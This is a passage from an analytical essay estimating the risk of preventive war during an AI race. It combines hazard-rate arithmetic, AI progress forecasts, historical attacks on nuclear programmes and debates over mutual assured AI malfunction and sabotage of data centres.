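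This formula makes it much less important to know exactly when the dangerous period began. Suppose rivals are mildly worried for four years, at a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, and then alarmed for a fifth year, at 6 per cent. The integral is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, so P is 7.7 per cent. Leaving out the four mild years would lower P only to 5.8 per cent. Applying the worst year's hazard to all five years would be a much more serious error, raising P to 26 per cent.

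A one-off risk p does not grow with time, so its annual rate, −ln(1 − p) / T, falls as the window of T years lengthens. For a one-off risk of 10 per cent, the annual rate is 10.5 per cent if the window is one year and 1.1 per cent if it is ten. This rate is an artificial average, because the danger may be concentrated in the single week when a cabinet decides whether to attack.

Most races carry both kinds of risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then (1 − p) × exp(−h × T), and the average annual rate is h − ln(1 − p) / T. The table compares two races that differ only in length, each with a continuing risk of 1 per cent a year and a one-off risk of 5 per cent.

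| | Length, years | Average rate, per cent a year | Total risk, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast race | 2 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Slow race | 10 | 1.5 | 14.0 |

The fast race carries more than twice as much risk per year, but the slow race carries twice as much in total because it lasts longer. Two people who disagree about which race is more dangerous may therefore agree on every input, if one means annual risk and the other means total risk.

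### Windows of unknown length

Nobody knows T in advance. The simplest way to allow for this is to let the window close at random, at a constant rate of c per year, so that its mean length is 1/c. In any short slice of time, a catastrophe happens with a chance proportional to h and the window closes with a chance proportional to c. The catastrophe comes first with probability

P = h / (h + c)

At a hazard of 2 per cent a year and a mean length of five years (c = 0.2), the total risk is 0.02 / 0.22, or 9.1 per cent. A window of exactly five years gives 9.5 per cent. The random window carries slightly less risk because risk grows less than proportionally with time, so long windows raise the average by less than short ones lower it. A fifteen-year window, for example, carries less than three times the risk of a five-year one.

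The dangerous period can end in several ways, each with its own annual rate, and c is the sum of those rates. As an invented example, the leader might win at a rate of 0.08, the rivals catch up at 0.06, the belief collapse at 0.04 and an agreement take hold at 0.02, which makes c 0.2. If diplomats could raise the rate of agreement from 0.02 to 0.12, c would be 0.3, the mean length would fall to 3.3 years and P to 6.3 per cent. This calculation assumes that an agreement reduces risk only by ending the danger sooner. If negotiating a treaty also calmed both governments, h would fall as well.

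A constant closing rate is unrealistic, since a project with years of work left will not finish next week. But at these levels of risk, the shape of the distribution has little effect on the result if the mean is right. Forecasters usually give medians, which can be much lower than means. Under a constant closing rate with a mean of five years, the median is 3.5 years. Using the median as the length would give a total risk of 6.7 per cent instead of 9.1.

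### Whether speed raises the hazard

The comparison of fast and slow races held the continuing hazard constant, but speed may change it. A sudden shift in power frightens rivals more than a gradual one and gives them less time to think or negotiate.

Two contributors to the collection from Perry World House and RAND disagree about how the speed of the race affects the danger. Sarah Kreps places the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race that everyone could observe would shorten this period. Miles Brundage holds that speed is itself destabilising, because companies and governments in a hurry skimp on safety and security, and because the pace of change makes international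 crises likely.

Whether a fast or a slow race is more dangerous in total depends on how strongly speed raises the annual hazard. Suppose the average annual hazard is proportional to 1/T^α, where T is the length of the race and α measures the strength of that effect. The total hazard, which is the annual hazard multiplied by the length, is then proportional to T^(1−α). If α is 1, halving the length doubles the annual hazard and leaves the total unchanged. If α is below 1, the slow race is worse in total, which is enough for Kreps's argument. Brundage's argument makes the fast race worse in total only if α is above 1, so that halving the length more than doubles the annual hazard. Neither estimates α or anything like it, and a handful of historical windows is too little data to do so.

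Kreps's argument also assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and rival companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training and similar signs. That assumption looks doubtful. In November 2026, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A company in a close race has good reason to hide the facts that would calm a foreign government. The editors of the collection also ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely.

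The hazard cannot keep rising as the window shrinks, because a government needs time to notice a project, decide to attack and prepare. If these steps take nine months and the window lasts six, the estimate excludes a deliberate preventive attack but still includes a panicked reaction. The risk of a deliberate attack may therefore be highest for windows of medium length, which are short enough to frighten a government but still leave it time to act.

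### How fast AI is moving

No AI race window has yet ended, so all the evidence on its length is indirect. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes between AI automating AI research, which may happen soon, and progress then accelerating to superintelligence, which may follow but is not guaranteed. Early automation would shorten the warning time w, at least for governments that are already alarmed, and a strong feedback loop afterwards would shorten the conversion time v.

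The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates this time for a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's success to the human time. In January METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days for all models since 2019, and about every 131 days for those since 2023. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

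The horizon would have to double 6.2 times to grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That would take 22 months at the latest rate, 27 months at the rate since 2023 and 40 months at the rate since 2019. A one-year horizon is an arbitrary target, since nobody knows what horizon amounts to AGI, but the calculation shows how one could use the measure to set a warning time of two to three years.

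Errors in the time horizon itself have little effect on such a calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months.

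It is harder to know whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were constant, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of five doublings, about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so horizons on real work may be growing more slowly than METR's chart implies. METR's own update also suggests that models lag on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

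METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

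Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies. Some progress comes from using more computing power for training, so algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. After allowing for easy ideas running out, Cotra estimates about 10 times, close to what Anthropic's staff report informally. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious, arguing that the doubling refutes the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have stopped the acceleration, but that the shortage could still slow progress later.

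### Disagreement over dates

Informed people's forecasts for advanced AI still differ by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent and expected superintelligence in 2027. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who questioned them, expects it by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Kreps, writing in 2025, assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years off, which makes the earliest date 2040, the same as the median of Erdil, a sceptic.

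These forecasts can supply the closing rate c if one assumes that the window is already open and that only the arrival of superior AI will close it. A 50 per cent chance in the two years or so before 2029 corresponds to a rate of 0.33 a year, and a 20 per cent chance to 0.11. At a hazard of 2 per cent a year, P is 6 per cent on Kokotajlo's view and 16 per cent on Erdil's. The person who expects AI soonest gets the lower risk of war during the wait. (Kokotajlo's main worry is that humans will lose control of AI, which an estimate has to count separately.)

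Erdil's figure should be higher than 16 per cent. A 20 per cent chance in two years, followed by a median fourteen years away, implies a closing rate that falls over time, which gives the length of the period a long tail and a mean well above its median. But a hazard of 2 per cent a year is hard to believe for the 2030s if progress has slowed and governments have relaxed, so a forecaster who expects late dates should usually have a lower average hazard.

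### The American lead over China

In late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by some months. American laboratories also held stronger, unreleased models, so outsiders cannot measure the true lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives no number but judges the lead to be far shorter than the many years of slowdown that would make superintelligence safe.

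Even if a lead stays constant in months, the gap in capability can grow. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead makes the leader's time horizon about 3 times the follower's. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same lead would make it 10 times the follower's. A short lead might therefore matter in an intelligence explosion but not before. In the formula for T, the conversion time v would fall below L.

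Theft could erase the lead within days. Paul Christiano, who heads the safety research group Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if there is no slowdown. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also warns that China could steal such a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion unless the laboratories first secure their models and research secrets. Brundage cites RAND experts who think the companies are years away from reliable defences against sophisticated state attackers. He adds that a thief would still need enough computing power to adapt and run the stolen system. Theft would therefore let the follower match the leader's knowledge, but the follower would still be able to run fewer AI systems.

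### What a pause would change

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how much such measures would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

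| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
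| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement only weakly confirms them. None of the measures comes near the "extra year or two" that Amodei earlier hoped for.

How a pause affects the risk of war depends on when it happens. If rivals are not yet alarmed, a pause moves the whole window to a later date without changing its length. Once they are alarmed, each month of delay adds a month of risk. At a hazard of 2 per cent a year, a delay of 126 days adds about 0.7 percentage points, unless the pause also reassures the rivals and lowers the hazard. A pause by the leader alone also uses up its lead, L. If the pause lasts longer than L, the rival catches up and the window closes,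 which is why Lifland thinks that a slowdown of many years needs an international agreement.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause is in each state's interest when both consider an uncontrolled superintelligence harmful enough compared with the advantage of winning. If they expect less harm, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure of winning a race. On this model, evidence of rapid progress makes an agreement harder, unless it raises fear of losing control more than it raises confidence that superintelligence is possible. *Pacing the Frontier* adds that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the frontier deliberately. For now, an estimator should assign a low rate to the dangerous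 period ending by agreement.

### Whether there will be a clear window

Some sceptics doubt that any state will hold a lead long enough to matter. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. They also cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Brundage, who is not sceptical about AI, also expects other states to stay close behind by default. If they are right, the United States and China might take turns holding a narrow lead for years without either coming near dominance.

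This would not by itself make the period safe. The continuing risk depends only on the total time spent at each level of hazard, so ten six-month scares carry as much of it as one five-year window at the same level. One-off risks are worse when scares recur, because each scare may force a new decision on whether to attack. If each scare carries a one-off risk of 2 per cent, ten carry a combined risk of about 18 per cent. The sceptics' case lowers the estimate only if governments accept it and stop treating each new lead as a threat to their survival.

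## The chance that a state attacks to stop a rival's project

The attack probability s is the chance that a government uses force against a rival's project once it knows that the project is close to a decisive advantage. An attack on mere suspicion depends on what the government can detect, so it belongs with the detection probability d. A government that knows about the project will attack only if it expects waiting to leave it worse off than fighting and doubts that any deal would protect it.

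### Why a bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so almost every war has some settlement that would have left both better off. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives three reasons why sensible governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may conceal or exaggerate their strength and so misjudge each other. They may be fighting over something they cannot divide. Or one side may be unable to make a believable promise to honour the settlement later. Political scientists call this last obstacle the commitment problem, and it is their usual explanation for preventive war.

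In a simplified version of Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state dispute something that yields a benefit of 1 a year, and each values next year's benefit at 90 per cent of this year's. Holding it for ever is then worth 10. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would do it damage worth 2, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. Next year its chance of winning will be only 5 per cent, and a war would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5, so it would not fight and the rising state could take everything. The rising state can hand over at most this year's whole benefit today, which is worth 1, so the declining state does better by attacking. The rising state would gladly promise a fair share of later years' benefits to avoid the war, but both sides know that it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong.

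In general, if the declining state's chance of winning is x now and y next year, and war costs it k, attacking pays when

10x − k > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10y − k)

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only from 50 to 45 per cent, a war next year is still worth 2.5 to it, and the rising state has to keep offering at least that much. Peace can then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, more than the 3 from fighting now. Higher losses from war also remove the motive to attack. If k is 4.5, fighting now is worth only 0.5, and the declining state accepts even the fall to 5 per cent rather than attack.

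Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalised the result. Even when both sides know everything about each other, bargaining breaks down if power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot compensate its rival with what it has today. Powell also treated disputes over indivisible things as commitment problems, because two states could always settle them by lottery if each trusted the other to accept the result.

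Rapid progress in AI would aggravate these obstacles. States keep many of their promises because a cheated partner can retaliate later, but a state with an overwhelming lead need not fear retaliation. Faster research makes secrets more valuable and makes each side's information about the other go out of date sooner. Leaders would also be making decisions about technologies nobody has experience with, and they could blunder into a war that the model does not justify. AI might also reduce these obstacles, for example by helping to verify agreements, but governments would need time to trust such tools.

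### The attack condition

For a government looking at a particular target, the decision reduces to a comparison. Let a be the chance that an attack averts the loss of power, D the size of that loss as the leaders see it, e the chance that the attack escalates to nuclear war, and C the cost of that war. Attacking pays when

a × D > e × C

Suppose a strike has a 0.5 chance of averting a loss valued at 40 and a 0.3 chance of causing an escalation whose harm is valued at 100. The expected gain is 20 and the expected harm is 30, so the government holds back. If its leaders value the loss at 80, the expected gain rises to 40 and the attack is worthwhile. The break-even value is 60, and condemnation abroad or losses in the raid itself would raise it.

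The condition either holds or does not, and s is a probability only because outsiders do not know what the leaders believe. An estimator who thought D equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 80 would set s at one third, the share of that range above the break-even loss of 60. If the leaders put the chance of escalation at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the break-even loss falls to 40 and s doubles to two thirds. At 0.4, the break-even loss is 80 and s is zero. Estimates of s are this sensitive to the inputs whenever the two sides of the comparison are close.

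D also depends on several beliefs, whose probabilities are multiplied together. Patell and Guest list three claims that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to destroy the adversary's independence. Suppose Chinese leaders thought subjugation exactly as bad as nuclear war, at 100. If they gave each claim a probability of 50 per cent, given the ones before, D would be below 13. At 80 per cent each, D would be 51, which is still too low to justify the missile strike in the example. At 90 per cent each, D would be 73, which is high enough, so in this example the leaders would have to be close to certain of all three claims before attacking.

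An attack that only delays the leader's project can be enough to keep the attacker from losing the race. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month delay brings the rival level, whereas the same delay achieves little against a three-year lead. The short American lead described in the previous section therefore makes an attack more useful to China, but it also makes one less necessary, because China can hope to catch up peacefully.

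### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

The nearest historical parallel is the effort to keep rivals from building nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the attacks that states carried out or seriously considered up to 2012. The table below adds the American debate of the late 1940s and the Israeli and American bombing of Iran that began in June 2025. None of the targets listed had nuclear weapons at the time.

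| Target | Possible attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway several times |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | Some officers urged war; Truman never adopted the policy |
| China, early 1960s | United States | Considered and rejected |
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt | Planned, not carried out |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | Asked for American help and did not get it |
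| Iraq, 1980–98 | Iran, Israel, United States, Britain | Attacked |
| Iran, 1984–88 | Iraq | Attacked |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | India | Approved, then called off |
| India, 1984 | Pakistan | Considered |
| North Korea, 1991–94 | South Korea, United States | Considered; a diplomatic deal followed |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Attacked |
| Iran, from 2025 | Israel, United States | Attacked |

Some of the rejected plans were well advanced. Kennedy's options against China included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

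The rate of attack per nuclear programme depends on how serious an effort must be to count. About twenty states have made a serious attempt to get the bomb: Germany, Japan, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria, Brazil and Argentina. Rivals attacked the programmes of four of them (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria) before they had a weapon, a rate of 20 per cent. With so few cases, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. Adding states that merely explored the option might bring the list to thirty and the rate down to 13 per cent. Excluding attacks made during a war that had started for other reasons removes the attacks on Germany and lowers the rate on the original list to 15 per cent.

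These rates include programmes that no hostile state had reason to fear, such as Britain's. It might be better to estimate s from only the programmes that a government seriously considered attacking. There were ten of these, not counting the Soviet one, and four were attacked. That rate of 40 per cent is probably too high, because plans that a government quietly dropped are less likely to have left a record than actual attacks.

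A government that attacks a rival's project once may have to keep attacking, and each raid carries its own risk of escalation. Israel's destruction of the Iraqi reactor at Osiraq in 1981 is the best-known attack of this kind, but it was one of many on the same programme. Iran had slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, missed some it did not know about, and struck again in 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998. The Norwegian plant also needed repeated attacks. A raid in November 1943 dropped hundreds of bombs but set production back by only a few months.

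### What made attacks more likely

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), an early statistical study, covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation and the fear of international condemnation did not seem to deter them. In the journal version (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010), a history of violent conflict between the two states strongly raised the chance of an attack. Another team later reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate, which confirms the calculation but adds no cases.

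Leaders' accounts give more weight to the consequences of attacking than the study does. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the mission would be easy. Such concerns may well have decided these cases without showing up in a statistical comparison of so few attacks. The study also covered only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding that retaliation did not deter attackers cannot be applied to a conflict between the United States and China.

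Fuhrmann adds that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons targeted a non-democracy. This probably reflects which states were building bombs and who their enemies were. Most democracies that sought nuclear weapons were American allies, such as Britain, which the United States was very unlikely to attack. If the pattern instead reflected a reluctance to attack democracies, it would lower the chance that China attacks the United States but would not change the chance that the United States attacks China.

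The number of targets probably matters more for AI. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility, while Iran in 2012 had at least six that an attacker would have needed to destroy. Fuhrmann thought this made success much less likely but still possible, and American and Israeli leaders eventually attacked anyway.

The rate may also be rising. Horschig's replication data for *Turning a Blind Eye* show an upward trend in preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023, many of them covert. Covert violence has been more widespread than bombing. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes. Those nine make up 45 per cent of the list of twenty, more than twice the share that suffered military attacks.

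### When the target has nuclear weapons

The rate falls sharply once the target is armed. Ten states have had nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann's survey records an attack on the nuclear facilities of only one, Israel. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, when an American-led coalition was already bombing Iraq, but the missiles came nowhere near the plant. Governments considered attacks on three armed states: some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese facilities during the border crisis of 1969, and Libya looked for partners to attack Dimona after the Osiraq raid.

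Outside a war already under way, then, none of the ten armed states was attacked. As with the years without nuclear war, a record of zero gives little more than an upper bound on the chance of an attack, here 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The Jeffreys prior from the table of background estimates, which here adds half an attack in one extra case, gives a best estimate of 0.5 / 11, or about 5 per cent. Both sides were nuclear-armed in only two of the cases that governments considered, as they would be in a race between the United States and China.

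Deterrence only partly explains the low rate. Attacking a state that already has the bomb cannot prevent it from getting one, so a rival has less to gain. In an AI race, the target would already have nuclear weapons but its AI project would be unfinished, a combination that has almost never occurred in nuclear history. A rival would have as strong a motive to attack as Israel had in 1981, but would face a far greater danger of retaliation.

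Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack on a state's territory. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. The two countries were already at war, so the example is most relevant to a race that overlaps with another conflict. Mueller points out in the same volume that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

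### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect attacks on AI projects to be common enough, or at least credible enough, to stop anyone from seeking dominance. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state whether it succeeds or fails, because the rival will either lose control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. They therefore expect other states to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in the training of AI models and going as far as physical attacks on the data centres where the models are trained. They think MAIM largely exists already, but that states need to maintain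 it, for instance by agreeing on which steps count as escalation and by making data centres more transparent.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and puts a probability on each:

1. China comes to expect that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent).
2. Given that expectation, it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
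3. Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about a 25 per cent chance that attacks, or the threat of them, slow the race. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome that matters for a risk estimate. The 17 per cent figure is the closer of the two to s, but it is hard to compare with the historical rates because it includes cyberattacks and excludes attacks that do not cause a six-month delay.

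Delaney gives reasons both for and against expecting an attack. Few governments value anything above their own survival, and China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty after winning. Russia is a less obvious potential attacker, but it has less hope of winning an AI race itself. On the other hand, China's leaders may fear American retaliation or expect to copy the leading AI systems in time. They may also lack a clear moment to act, because the United States can add computing power gradually without ever appearing to attempt a breakout.

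In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr considers the threat itself implausible. Neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and its intelligence on the other's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr also thinks the analogy with the Cold War is backwards. The prospect of mutual destruction kept the peace because a first strike could not succeed, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Each would study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war.

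The two disagree about how hard the targets are. Delaney regards computing power as very concentrated and fairly easy to damage. Mazarr's hundreds of targets matter if the attacker wants to destroy a whole industry, but hitting only the few sites where the leading project trains its models might be enough to delay it by six months. The attacker would still have to know which sites those are, and the leader could move some of the work. Delaney's view of the targets is probably nearer the truth for a close follower with good intelligence, and Mazarr's for a state far behind.

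They also differ on the kind of progress to expect. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that there is no single moment when a rival becomes desperate. In the commitment problem model, this would lower s a great deal, because governments can bargain over many small shifts in place of one large one. The recent acceleration of AI research described in the previous section makes such gradual progress harder to count on.

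In Root's game models of the race, sabotage appears even without a danger of conquest. The first model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which can be illustrated with invented payoffs. If both states leave each other's projects alone, each gets 3. If both sabotage, each gets 2. If only one does, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim gets 1. Each state does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both end up with 2, although both would get 3 by cooperating. In Root's version, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, yet mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse.

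It is surprising that repetition makes things worse, because in the textbook version repetition allows cooperation by making each player fear later punishment for behaving badly. That fear is weaker in a race that someone can win for good, since a defeated state may never be able to punish the winner. A model of this kind shows what follows from its payoffs, but it can't be used to estimate how likely real governments are to have them.

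### Why RAND's researchers think war unlikely

Burdette and Demelash reached their low estimate of the risk by working through three scenarios for preventive war over AGI. The revised version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, treats the risk as depending on what leaders believe about the technology. By the logic of the commitment problem, an attack would be most likely if leaders believed that AGI would bring a large shift in power, that the shift would come soon and fast, that the winner would keep its lead, and that an attack could prevent the shift. A government that rejects any of these beliefs has much less reason to attack.

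The newsletter Import AI concluded from this work that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become prepares them for it but may also make a preventive attack more likely. An estimator who expects officials to take AI more seriously each year should let s rise during the window.

Fearon's chapter for Perry World House and RAND gives a reason to doubt the first of those beliefs. Fearon, who thirty years earlier described how a shift in power leads to preventive war, argues that AGI would not shift power between nuclear states enough to cause one. A successful first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, following a plan with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. The defender can add decoys, randomize its deployments, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or deliver bombs by means other than missiles. North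 Korea still deters an invasion, though its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. Economic growth from AGI would therefore help a state much less against a nuclear rival than it would have in a conflict before nuclear weapons.

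Fearon in effect claims that, in the formula for the commitment problem, a nuclear-armed state's future strength, y, stays close to its present strength, x. If leaders agree, D is small and s is close to zero. The argument is persuasive about conquest but weaker about threats short of conquest. Cyberweapons or drones might still bring the "subnuclear dominance" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize contested territory. China might fear losing its position around Taiwan even if it never feared occupation, though it is doubtful that it would risk nuclear war to prevent that loss.

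China may also prefer to wait for other reasons. According to Mueller, its leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to steal what it can and put the technology to better use. In that case, an attack would damage the research they hoped to copy. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and don't see a moment of defeat approaching. Such views can change in less time than a window lasts, as American views of Soviet missiles did in the 1970s.

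Burdette and Demelash rank an attack to preserve a monopoly as the highest risk, and it fits the attack condition well. A state that already has AGI may have better weapons and intelligence, and may think itself safer from retaliation. If it put its chance of success at 0.8 and the chance of escalation at 0.1, its break-even loss would be 12.5, against 60 for the follower in the earlier example. The leader would lose less than the follower by waiting, but a smaller loss is enough to justify its attack. An estimate that assumes only the weaker side attacks will therefore understate s late in the race.

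### Cyberattack, sabotage or missiles

Possible attacks differ greatly in their consequences. Delaney ranks them from least to most severe, starting with cyberattacks on training and data centres. The next step is untraceable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections. The steps above that are frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to disable electronics across a continent. Delaney expects China to be much less willing to take each step than the one before it.

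The attack condition explains why. The missile strike figures in this table come from the earlier example, and the others are invented. The loss from escalation is again 100.

| Means | Chance of averting the loss | Chance of escalation | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Missile strike | 0.5 | 0.3 | 60 |

A government with all three options will choose the one with the best net result. If its leaders value the loss at 80, the missile strike is worth 40 − 30 = 10, but sabotage is worth 16 − 5 = 11. A missile strike has a positive net value above a loss of 60, but it is the best choice only above about 83. The estimator who thought D lay between 20 and 80, and set s at one third, would now have to conclude instead that some kind of attack is certain and that the first move will not be a missile strike.

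Covert sabotage puts off a missile strike only as long as it works. If it fails to stop the project, the leaders face the original choice again, with less time and perhaps with their sabotage exposed. Delaney argues that gradual escalation helps by letting China show the United States how seriously it takes the danger and by leaving time to negotiate de-escalation. Gradual escalation also gives both sides several occasions to misjudge each other.

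Defences can also push an attacker to escalate. Securing data centres against hackers makes cyberattacks less likely to succeed and missiles relatively more attractive. Delaney therefore suggests that those who want MAIM to work should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. A government that also worries about theft would have reason to reject this advice. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend making the whole AI industry more resilient. Spare capacity and dispersed sites make every kind of attack less likely to succeed, so they lower s without favouring missiles over hacking. Mueller warns that defences work only if attacking is risky for the attacker. A government that risks almost nothing by attacking will try even when it is unlikely to succeed. In the attack condition, the right-hand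 side is then close to zero, and the left-hand side remains above it.

The location of data centres can move s and e in opposite directions. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people and is less likely to start a war. This lowers e but raises s, because a safer attack is more tempting. Mueller notes that a state can make its threat of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians. That uses civilians as shields, and it lowers s but raises e. Since the window probability depends on s × e, neither policy is obviously better for reducing the total risk.

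### Red lines and threats

Two kinds of red line affect s. The follower can announce what the leader must not do, and the leader can announce which attacks it will punish.

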